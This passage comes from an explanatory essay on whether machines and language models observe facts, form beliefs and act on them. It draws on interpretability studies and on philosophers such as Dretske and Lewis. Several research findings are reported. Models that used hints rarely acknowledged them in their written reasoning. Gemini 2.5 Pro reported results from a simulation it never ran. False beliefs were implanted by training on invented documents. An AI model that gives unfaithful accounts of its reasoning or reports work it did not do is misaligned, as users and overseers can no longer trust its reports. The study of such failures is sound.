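Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the models used the computation stored at the dots. They used 500 pairs of questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", with the two questions in each pair adding the same number to different people's ages. They then copied the computation at the dots from one question into the other. With a hundred dots, the answer that fitted the copied age rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and it became the model's actual answer in 13 percent of cases. The copying affected the conclusion,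 but less than the switch from Texas to California did.

### How many steps a model can take without writing

Each reasoning step that a network takes without writing it out uses some of its layers, so the number of such steps is limited. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, measured the limit with questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Greenblatt chose largely unrelated facts with many possible answers, to make guessing and memorised shortcuts less likely.

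| Model | Two-step questions answered correctly | Three-step questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini are from runs in which the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Without the filler, Gemini got 46 percent and 18 percent. Gemini's scores are a little uncertain, because Greenblatt could not switch off its written reasoning and counted any response that included some as wrong.

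Part of the difficulty is recalling the facts. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it might need, so that each step only required matching text. With the tables and the question repeated, it made no mistakes on questions with two or three steps and answered over 75 percent of four-step questions correctly.

Small models may lack the ability altogether. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, on about the simplest possible two-step question. The prompt listed three people's birth years and who was born in the same year as whom. The models then had to give a birth year that was not stated directly. No model reliably did better than guessing among the three years.

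The largest models have improved quickly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 reached about 3 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every year, which would have brought it to about 7 minutes by 2028. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, that later model's results are already consistent with a 30-minute estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, which was based on mathematics alone. Astra improved especially on tasks with sequential steps, including chains of look-ups. The three-step limit that Greenblatt found at the start of 2026 was therefore probably a limit of those models, not of networks in general.

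Scores like these show that a model reaches conclusions that follow from facts it knows. They are weaker evidence than an intervention about what causes the model to reach those conclusions, since better shortcuts could also raise the score.

### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like the easiest place to apply the test, because every sentence stays in the context and can affect what comes later. The written steps could be a series of beliefs, each arising from the ones before.

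The written reasoning could also be a valid argument for something the model had already concluded. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two possibilities in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions. They tracked each model's answer through its reasoning in three ways. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far, and they got a forced answer by cutting the reasoning short and making the model choose at once. They also used a monitor, another language model that read the text so far and judged whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

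On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could predict the answer. In one case, the probe was over 90 percent confident of its answer before DeepSeek-R1 had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went over all four options three times.

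The results differ on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All three methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose, with 0 meaning the rates were the same. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227.

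Of these methods, forcing a model to answer before it finishes its argument comes closest to an intervention. If the model gives the same answer with most of the argument missing, the missing part did not produce the answer. On hard questions, the model usually needs the text. But this method doesn't show which sentences it needs, because it removes everything after a certain point instead of changing one premise.

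Words like "wait" or a sudden realisation in the text seem to be linked to changes in the model's belief. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered or changed course about half as often per step when the probe was highly confident throughout. In a question about Python code, the model first favoured an answer that suited an older version, then noticed that the question specified Python 3, and the text and the probe changed together. The order was generally unclear, though. On the easier questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reconsiderations tended to come after shifts in the probe, while in GPT-OSS changes of course tended to come before them. These patterns depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift, so they do not establish whether the text causes the change of belief or reflects it.

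Written reasoning can also leave out a premise that affected the conclusion. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Chen and others, who put hints about the answer in prompts. In many settings, reasoning models that used a hint acknowledged it less than 20 percent of the time. An observer who took the text as the whole argument would attribute the conclusion to the wrong beliefs. The same review cites a more encouraging finding by Emmons and others that models have difficulty hiding what they are doing from a reader when a task is too hard to do without written steps.

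### Implanted facts and their consequences

All these experiments trace conclusions back to the beliefs behind them. One can also give a model a new belief and see what it concludes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this to Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims, one at a time, including that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

They compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model: asserting it persuasively in the model's instructions, editing the particular weights that seem to hold the fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news stories and textbook pages, written as if the claim were true.

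The tests looked for consequences of the claim instead of asking about it directly. A model that believed ovens should be hotter should write different code for a smart oven, give different advice about burns in a commercial kitchen, and make a different rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance, since heat wears out ovens. Instructions and invented documents both led the model to draw such consequences for most claims. The surgical edits did not, often implanting only the claim itself or one of its consequences and leaving the model's other beliefs unchanged.

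The edit seems the purest of the three interventions because it aims to alter only one belief. The more likely explanation for its failure is that it changed how the model completes certain sentences, like altering a few entries in Block's list, without changing the state that the model's other conclusions depend on. A less likely explanation is that the model doesn't reason from its beliefs about baking.

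The success of the documents is also hard to interpret, because Slocum and colleagues generated them from descriptions that included supporting evidence and possible implications of each claim. If a document mentions burns in bakeries, the model can repeat that consequence without inferring it. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of the description, but this could be because variety helps a model form a usable belief or because it supplies more ready-made consequences. The best evidence for inference is that training also changes answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it really weakens with the square, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A stricter experiment would keep a chosen consequence out of every document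 and then test whether the model infers it.

The instructions raise a different problem, because people can reason from things they do not believe. A lawyer can work out what would follow if a witness were telling the truth. The model with persuasive instructions drew the right consequences from the claim, but it often gave up the claim when another model argued against it or when the researchers told it to answer from first principles. It may only have been supposing the claim for the sake of the task. Models trained on documents mostly held on to their claims, even after over a thousand tokens of critical written reasoning.

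Blatantly false claims fared worse. The model trained on a false inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a passage stating the law and asked what was false, it correctly picked out the law. Its answers to the physics problems followed from the law, and the training that implanted the law caused them. This is good evidence that the model reasoned from the law, but much weaker evidence that the model believed it.

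## When a machine's beliefs come from observation

The language model that learned a false law of gravity could reason from the law, but invented documents, rather than any fact about gravity, had caused the model to believe it. The belief therefore doesn't meet the observation test, which requires that true propositions about a machine's surroundings cause the machine to believe them.

McCarthy and Hayes explained causes in terms of what a change would prevent, so their test depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A machine observes that the room is cold if three conditions hold: the room is cold, the machine believes that it is cold, and the machine would not have believed this if the room had been warm.

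The heating controller's beliefs about the room and the window count as observations. Its bit c copies the cold sensor's signal at each tick, so if somebody warms the room, c changes to 0 at the next tick. The belief that the heater should run comes from the controller's other beliefs, so it is an inference, not an observation.

Now suppose that the contacts in the cold sensor weld together, so that it sends 1 whatever the temperature.

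| Cold sensor | Room | c at the next tick | Belief about the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Cold | 1 | True |
| Working | Warm | 0 | True |
| Stuck | Cold | 1 | True |
| Stuck | Warm | 1 | False |

To find out whether a machine observes a fact, one has to change the fact or wait for it to change. On a cold night the broken controller has a true belief and the heater comes on as it should. Inspecting the controller's memory, or comparing its beliefs with a wall thermometer through a week of frost, would not reveal the fault.

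McCarthy and Hayes do not say how many true propositions have to become beliefs. It can't be all of them, since the controller has no beliefs about the colour of the walls. A sensor that misses half of all cold nights but never gives a false alarm would still produce observations, though fewer.

### True beliefs that are not observations

A machine's beliefs can match the facts for a long time without depending on them. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) imagines that one person's phone happens to ring whenever a stranger dials somebody else's number. However long the coincidence lasts, the ringing carries no information about the stranger. Similarly, a thermometer that reads 72 °F carries information about its own room, because it would have read something else if that room had been cooler, but it carries none about another room that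 happens to be equally warm.

Even a lawful connection can fail the 1969 test. Dretske points out that a barometer's reading depends on the present weather and so, indirectly, on future weather. But preventing tomorrow's rain would not change today's reading. By McCarthy and Hayes's definition of a cause, a machine wired to a barometer can observe the air pressure but has to infer the rain.

In *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961), H. P. Grice discussed impressions that are true by luck. Somebody might seem to see a clock on a shelf only because a scientist is stimulating their brain, while a clock really is there. The counterfactual rules this out, as it does the stuck sensor on a cold night, because the person would have had the same impression if the shelf had been empty.

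David Lewis's *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980) contains a harder case. A blind person has electrodes in the brain that produce the experience of one particular landscape. A light meter switches them on when the scene ahead is bright enough, and by chance the scene ahead is that landscape in full sun. The landscape causes the experience, the experience matches it, and in the dark there would have been no experience. Still, the person doesn't see the landscape, since a bright car park would have produced the same experience. Lewis concluded that seeing requires that many different scenes would have produced suitably different experiences.

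The controller can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its cold sensor is dead, and on a cold evening the tenant plugs in a fan heater, which sends a surge through the wiring and sets c to 1. The cold caused the belief, and the controller would not have had it on a warm evening. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. But plugging in a kettle would also have set c to 1, and c would have stayed at 0 in the cold if nobody had been home. If every cold spell produced a surge and nothing else did, the wiring would work as a cold sensor. So the counterfactual should hold across the conditions in which the machine has to work, not just on that evening.

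In one of Dretske's examples, a friend has agreed to signal their arrival by knocking three times, pausing, and knocking three times again. You hear this and believe your friend has arrived, but you would have believed it on hearing any knock. Your belief is true and your friend caused it, but you don't know that your friend is there, because the pattern that carried the information played no part in producing your belief.

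Requiring a wide pattern of dependence excludes some cases that many people would count as observation. For example, a technician might stand ready to force c to 1 if it ever drops to 0, but never intervene because the room stays cold and the sensor works normally. Many people would say that the controller observes the cold, even though c would also have been 1 in a warm room. Lewis considered a similar case about vision and concluded that the person does not see. The same conclusion about the controller seems right for anyone who needs to rely on it while the technician is there. But someone who wants to know whether the sensor works can reasonably ignore the technician, so whether the controller counts as observing the cold depends partly on what one holds fixed.

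### States that carry information

Some researchers have treated a machine's knowledge as nothing more than reliable dependence. *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) describes this situated-automata approach, in which knowledge is a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. The paper contrasts it with the usual approach in AI, in which a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences.

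Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, give an exact definition. Start with all the histories that the laws governing the machine and its surroundings allow. For a location a in the machine, such as one bit of memory, and a value v:

Mₐ(v) = all pairs of a history and a time at which a has the value v

When a has the value v, it carries the information that w if w is true at every pair in Mₐ(v). In a controller whose sensor cannot fail, c is 1 only when the room was cold at the last reading, so c carries that information when it is 1.

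If one location carries one piece of information and another carries a second, the two together carry both, along with everything that follows logically from them. Hintikka's logic of belief had the same feature, which made it unrealistic for people. This isn't a problem here because the machine doesn't have to work out the consequences to carry them, so it may carry information it can't use.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling used the theory to design machines. A programmer describes how the world behaves and which conditions the machine should track, and a compiler does the logical reasoning in advance and produces a circuit that updates in a fixed time. In one example, a location stores a lower bound on the age of a person called Fred. The value [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14, and the 1 marks the bound as valid. Given another bound of [1, 18], the circuit keeps the larger number. If the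 programmer has stated that 18-year-olds can vote, the compiler can add a circuit that compares the bound with 18 and records whether Fred is known to be old enough, so the finished machine doesn't store the voting rule itself.

They also prove that such a machine is never wrong as long as its inputs are true. Its starting state represents something true, and each later state represents only what must follow from the previous state and the latest input.

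The stuck sensor shows the drawback of this guarantee. If welded contacts are among the possible histories, then c is sometimes 1 in a warm room, and it carries only the information that the room was cold or the contacts have welded. If the designer leaves welded contacts out, c carries the information that the room was cold, but the theory no longer covers a controller whose contacts weld. Either way, one can't say that the controller mistakenly believes the room is cold, as a repairer naturally would.

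A weaker definition might require only that the fact be very probable. Dretske, who also requires certainty, rejects this for several reasons. Suppose 90 percent were enough, and a signal made each of two independent facts 91 percent probable. The signal would carry the information that each fact holds, but not that both do, since the probability of both is only about 83 percent. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even if every link passed it on. Any threshold below certainty would also be arbitrary. And if you draw a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, even though the probability is 94 percent.

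Dretske treats some conditions as fixed so that certainty remains attainable. The spring in a gauge could break, but anyone who counted every such possibility would have to conclude that no gauge measures anything. Dretske admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. Rosenschein and Michal Irani developed a version of situated automata with probabilities, but found another difficulty. A fact that is very probable given the state of one component may be very improbable given the states of others. For instance, c makes a cold room likely, but not once we also consider another bit that records a fault in the sensor.

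### Why a believer must be able to be wrong

Dretske's account of belief allows for mistakes. Information is always true, he says, but a state whose role is to carry a certain kind of information can fail to carry it. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water, even where a careless mapmaker has put a lake in the wrong place. Similarly, a child who has learned to recognise birds and then calls an aeroplane a bird has a false belief, because the aeroplane has triggered a state that the child developed to carry information about birds.

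The designer gave c the role of carrying information about cold, so when welded contacts set c to 1 in a warm room, the controller has a false belief, which is the natural way to describe the stuck sensor.

A simpler theory, on which a state means whatever causes it, leaves no room for error, because anything that could cause the state by mistake would become part of its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates this with Joan, who glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. On the simpler theory, her state must mean "a cat or a small fox", because both can cause it, so she has made no mistake.

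However, roles can be hard to determine. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are mostly food in a pond. In a laboratory, it will also snap at a pellet. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the frog's internal state means.

| What the state means | A fly passes | An edible moth passes | A pellet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, dark, moving thing is there. | True | True | True |
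| Frog food is there. | True | True | False |
| A fly is there. | True | False | False |

Ruth Millikan argues that the frog's visual state represents "frog food", because the system that uses the state to catch prey could do its job only when there was food. Karen Neander argues that it represents "a small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's visual system does not respond to nutritional value, so evolution could not have selected it for doing so.

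The observation test gives different results for these readings. If nothing small and dark had been moving there, the frog would not have snapped, so it clearly observes small, dark, moving things. If there had been no food, the frog would still have snapped at a pellet, though not at empty air. So whether it observes food depends on whether pellets are among the alternatives that matter, and in most ponds they are not.

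The most modest interpretation of a machine's beliefs passes this test most easily. On that interpretation, the electric blanket control on the cold window sill believes, correctly, that the air around it is cold, and the heating controller believes only that its sensor line carries a 1. Such beliefs are rarely false, but they don't explain why anyone would install the devices or what has gone wrong when one reacts to a cold draught. McCarthy's requirement that beliefs should explain behaviour in terms of goals supports the bolder interpretations.

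Dretske later suggested another reason to prefer a bold reading, using the example of ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets. The magnets guide the bacteria down to the oxygen-free mud they need, but someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death. Because the bacteria have only one way of finding the mud, there seems to be no answer to whether they mistook the way to it or correctly followed a magnetic field. Dretske proposed that a state clearly represents a distant fact only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect that fact. The controller can't learn new ways to detect cold. A language model with tools comes much closer, since it might learn that a room is cold from a message, a photograph or a heating bill.

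Biological functions usually depend on history. If a lightning strike in a scrapyard assembled an exact copy of the heating controller, nobody would have given its parts a role, so on most theories of this kind the copy would have no beliefs. McCarthy and Hayes's tests ignore history, so the copy would do as well on them as the original.

### Two crashes in which the sensors worked

Accidents involving self-driving cars show that observation requires more than a working sensor. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each switch it stopped using her earlier positions, so it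 failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software recognised a bicycle directly in the car's lane. Herzberg's presence had caused it to believe for several seconds that something was there, and that belief passes the observation test. But her presence never caused it to believe that a pedestrian was crossing the road, which was the belief the situation required.

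In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the recall report Cruise filed with the US road safety regulator, the car tried to pull over because its software had wrongly identified the crash as a side collision. In a technical review that Cruise published in 2024, the engineering firm Exponent found that the woman's legs had been visible to one of the car's cameras. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

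Dretske describes a harmless version of this. Somebody glances round a well-lit room and sees 28 people but doesn't count them. The experience contains the information that there are 28, but the person doesn't come to believe it. By Rosenschein's definition, the Cruise car may well have carried the information that somebody was beneath it. But it believed that something had struck its side, and its designers had chosen pulling over as the response to that.

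### The parrot and the thermometer

Some philosophers think that a response to a fact can be reliable and fallible and still not be enough for a belief that comes from observation. Suppose a parrot has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. It responds reliably, and it can make mistakes in odd lighting. In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Robert Brandom denies that the parrot is reporting that something is red, because it can't use its squawk as a reason for anything. A person who makes the same sounds knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green.

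In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars held that somebody who reports that a thing is green must also know that such reports are a reliable sign of green things. Brandom develops Sellars's view but relaxes this condition by letting other people vouch for the reporter's reliability.

In McCarthy and Hayes's terms, Brandom holds that nothing passes the observation test unless it also does some reasoning with the result. The heating controller does a little, because its belief about the cold can lead to the belief that the heater should run, so it does slightly better than the parrot. Dretske would reject the requirement, because he wanted an account on which a frog, a rat or his own dog could know things without handling reasons and evidence.

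A language model has nearly the opposite problem to the parrot's. It can produce many of the claims that follow from "That's red", but a model trained only on text has never observed anything red. Facts can still influence its beliefs in several ways.

| Route | How the fact reaches the model | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | People write about the fact, and training on their writing changes the weights. | The text is false, or the fact changes after training. |
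| Context | A user or a document states the fact in the current conversation. | The user is mistaken or lying. |
| Tools | The model runs a search, program or instrument, and other software puts the result in the context. | The tool is faulty, or the model never ran it. |

A model's belief that Canberra is Australia's capital depends on the fact through a long chain of testimony, much as most people's beliefs about distant capitals do. If the capital had been Sydney, people would have written so, and models would have learned it. But training on invented documents can make a model believe that cakes bake at 450 °F. Those documents work like a stuck sensor, because they would produce the same belief whatever the right temperature was. Dretske mentions a gullible man who believes almost anything people tell him. His beliefs are not a reliable guide to the facts in general, but he can still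 know that there are elephants in the garden when he sees them himself.

Models come closest to observing the world directly when they use tools. If an agent queries a thermometer and the reading enters its context, a warmer room would have produced a different reading and probably a different belief. An experimenter can test this directly by changing the temperature or the tool's output while keeping the user's request the same.

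### Updating on uncertain evidence

Most evidence makes a proposition more or less probable without settling it. Bayes' theorem gives the credence that somebody should have after receiving a piece of evidence. Suppose a room is cold on 30 percent of evenings, and its sensor signals "cold" on 90 percent of cold evenings and 20 percent of warm ones. After a "cold" signal, the credence that the room is cold should be:

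(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

If a second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, also signals "cold", the same calculation starts from 0.66 and gives about 0.90. A sensor stuck at "cold" sends that signal every evening, warm or cold, so the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 both become 1. Somebody who knows that the sensor is stuck should learn nothing from its signal and keep a credence of 0.3.

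Filbry and colleagues found models more coherent within one chat than across several. To also test how well models update their beliefs on new evidence, they invented proteins with made-up properties, so that no model could have read about them, and put all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. In one case, four proteins were equally likely before a single measurement. That measurement was about 29 times as likely for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two. The exact answer is 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357. With written reasoning, it gave the exact answer.

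They measured the distance from the exact answer by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over the possibilities, where p is the exact probability and q is the model's. It is zero for a perfect answer, about 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning, and very large when a model rules out something that is still quite possible. That mistake is especially serious because, under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

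The same pattern held more widely. When models chose experiments and updated their beliefs without written reasoning, the probability they ended up giving the right protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. With written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner. The researchers also had models play twenty questions about animals, and checked whether their updates followed from their own judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer. With reasoning, Gemma's updates were mostly consistent with its judgments for up to ten questions.

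A harder version of the protein task has no exact formula, so a solver needs to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes described a simulation anyway and reported results it had never computed. Here are its answers to one such problem under different conditions.

| Protein | Near-exact answer | No code, with an imaginary simulation | No code, told not to simulate | With code |
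|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The imaginary simulation is a clear failure of observation. The model's text described a result and drew a conclusion from it, but no simulation had produced that result. When the model used real code, its answer was almost exact. When Gemma likewise had no way to run code, its text noted this and went straight to a rough calculation.

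The prompts in these tasks supplied the starting probabilities and stated what every measurement meant, so the results show that models can now respond correctly to evidence in their context. The tasks did not test whether models can judge how reliable their evidence is, which an agent at work has to do for itself.

### Beliefs that track evidence inside a network

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues looked for beliefs inside a model rather than in the probabilities it states as output. They trained small networks to predict sequences of symbols produced by a hidden process, which in one experiment had three possible states. An ideal observer who saw only the symbols would keep a probability for each hidden state and update all three by Bayes' theorem after every symbol.

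Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points that the ideal observer can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the network's activations reproduced this fractal. Nobody had trained the network to represent the hidden states, but it had apparently learned to because doing so helps predict the next symbol. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, later examined how such networks do this. The first layer combines evidence from many earlier symbols in parallel, rather than updating one symbol at a time. The result is approximate, and later layers refine it.

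A linear map of this kind is a probe, so it can't show that the network uses what it represents. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, went further by intervening. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. The user had fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

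One version of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, was trained on the user's true choices. Another was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong because the assistant had to guess from limited evidence. The version trained on these guesses agreed with the ideal assistant 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the version trained on the true choices. This is likely because the right answer to an early round often goes beyond what the evidence supports, while a good guess reflects exactly what the evidence supports.

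Probes detected beliefs about the user's preferences in both versions, and did so more accurately in the version trained on guesses. These beliefs responded to evidence much as they should. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made little difference, as Bayes' theorem requires.

To test whether the beliefs affected the recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 cases in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as for cheap flights. They blended this average into the model's activations in other cases and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The version trained on guesses scored 0.77. The version trained on true answers scored 0.52, close to chance, so it seems to have hardly used the beliefs the probes found. A random change of the same size to the activations had almost no effect on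 the recommendations.

Changing a single token at a single layer did nothing, so the researchers had to alter 33 tokens across eight layers. This fits Piotrowski and colleagues' account, in which the network gathers evidence from many places at once. The heating controller, by contrast, holds its whole belief in one bit. Probes could still read the model's belief in the upper layers, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

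For the version trained on true answers, Tsvilodub and colleagues also fed the decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula for choosing a flight, and agreement rose from 69 to 78 percent. The model contained more information about the user than its recommendations showed, so a test of its behaviour alone would have underestimated what it had observed.

### Observing its own states

McCarthy and Hayes's sixth question concerns beliefs about one's own beliefs, and the observation test applies to these too. A model that writes "I am thinking about the sea" may be right by luck or may have inferred it from the conversation. The model has observed its own state only if that state caused the report.

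Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey found the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey told the model beforehand that this might happen, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never reported an injection when there was none.

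An injected pattern for "sea" could make a model write about the sea without noticing anything, just as the knock in Dretske's example would frighten a fly whatever the pattern of the knock. But in the successful cases the model reported an unusual thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own text.

A positive report is therefore good evidence of an injection, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. Suppose the prior probability of an injection is 0.5, and the model detects one in five injections with no false alarms. If the model reports nothing, the probability should fall only to about 0.44.

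*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found the same 20 percent rate in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, but the ability largely disappeared when the researchers asked the question in other ways, such as multiple choice. The model was much better at judging how strong an injection was, picking the right one of four levels up to 70 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It may observe that something has disturbed its activations but often fail to observe what that was.

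Lindsey also showed that such observation can go wrong. When Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, as the observation test requires, but tampering with that state gave the model a false belief about what it had intended.

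## When a machine acts on its beliefs

In the action test, McCarthy and Hayes asked whether a machine does something when it believes that it should. This is the usual order, in which a belief leads to an action. The model that made up a reason for writing "bread" reversed this order, since it gave the reason only after the word was written.

The heating controller passes this test. Its bit h stands for the belief that the heater should run, and the heater runs whenever h is 1. If an engineer sets h to 1 by hand in a warm room, the heater comes on, so the belief causes the action.

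It passes a little too easily, though. We read h as "the heater should run" partly because h switches the heater on, and if an observer could give that kind of label to whatever switches a device on, every device would pass. But the label has some independent support here, because h also follows from the controller's beliefs about the cold and the window in a way that makes sense for a heater.

### Three versions of the test

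Suppose an engineer adds a cut-out that keeps the heater off while electricity is expensive, whatever the value of h. On a cold evening at the peak price, the controller believes that the heater should run but does not run it, so it fails the 1969 test. An observer could avoid this result by reading h as "the room needs heating", which is only one consideration in deciding whether to run the heater. But then the only thing in the controller that represents a decision about what to do is the signal to the heater, and that signal trivially agrees with what the controller does.

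In 1979, McCarthy asked whether a machine does what it believes will achieve its goals, avoiding the word "should". Allen Newell turned this idea into a law in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). His principle of rationality holds that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer has to ascribe to an agent to predict its behaviour using this principle.

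With the cut-out, the controller has two goals, a warm room and a small bill. Newell added the rules that all actions leading to a goal are acceptable and that an agent with several goals prefers an action that serves them all. At the peak price no action serves both of the controller's goals, so the rules do not determine what it will do. Newell accepted that such predictions would often be incomplete.

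Expected utility fills the gap by assigning a value to every outcome and a credence to every possible state of the world. The agent then picks the action with the highest average value, weighted by credence. The sensible controller described earlier expected to lose 9 by not heating after a "cold" signal. If heating costs 2 at night and 12 at the peak price, the heater should run at night and stay off at the peak, which is what the cut-out makes it do.

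None of the three versions requires the belief to be true. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had a false belief about the crash and acted on it just as its designers intended.

### Weakness of will and the unnerved climber

People sometimes judge that one action would be better and freely do another. Donald Davidson's *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) describes a man who gets into bed after a hard day and remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He weighs the small benefit to his teeth against a spoiled night and decides it would be better, on the whole, to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway.

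Davidson thought that such a person makes two judgments that do not contradict each other. One is that staying in bed is better given all the reasons he has considered. The other, which he acts on, is simply that getting up is better. His mistake is to act on a judgment that those reasons, taken together, do not support.

This is a problem for the 1969 test, because "should" could refer to either judgment. If it refers to the judgment based on all the reasons, the man in bed fails even though he obviously has beliefs, so the test needs exceptions. If it refers to the judgment that goes with the action, he passes, and so does everyone else who acts intentionally.

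An observer using the version about goals would find nothing wrong when the man brushes his teeth against his better judgment. He wants both healthy teeth and sleep, and brushing gets him one while staying put gets him the other. With expected utility, the observer can detect the weakness, but only if she knows how much he values each. If she infers those values from his choice, she will conclude that he cared more about his teeth and miss the weakness. She needs evidence of his judgment that does not come from the choice itself.

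In *Freedom to Act* (1973) Davidson raised a different problem. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, though he never chose to let go. His belief and his wish caused him to do what he believed would achieve his goal, but he did not do it for that reason. All three versions would count this as a success, because they depend only on how the action compares with the belief, not on how the belief led to the action.

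McCarthy's account of deliberate action has the same problem. He called a machine's output deliberate if different intentions would have led to a different output. But the climber would have held on if he had not wanted to get rid of the weight, so his slip counts as deliberate by this definition.

When people act for a reason, what they do changes with their beliefs about what would work. But if the climber had believed that tugging the rope twice would release the other man, the thought would have unnerved him just as much, and his grip would still have loosened without any tugging. To tell acting for a reason from cases like his, an experimenter should try replacing a belief with a different one, as well as removing it. This is probably only part of the answer, since Davidson himself despaired of stating in general how a belief has to cause an action.

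### A refused bet

A bet makes the link between belief and action easy to calculate. Say that a model gives an event a probability of 0.6, and somebody offers it a gain of 2 points if the event happens against a loss of 1 if it does not. The bet is worth:

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8

Refusing is worth 0 and the bet breaks even at a credence of 1/3, so a model that gives a credence of 0.6 and still refuses is far from the borderline. Smolin and Wilder ask whether such a refusal shows that the model never had a coherent belief. There are several other explanations, and they predict different behavior from the model afterwards.

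| Why the model might refuse | What one would then expect |
|---|---|
| Its credence is really below 1/3. | It also declines other actions that need a credence of 1/3. |
| A loss matters to it more than three times as much as an equal gain. | It accepts if the odds improve enough. |
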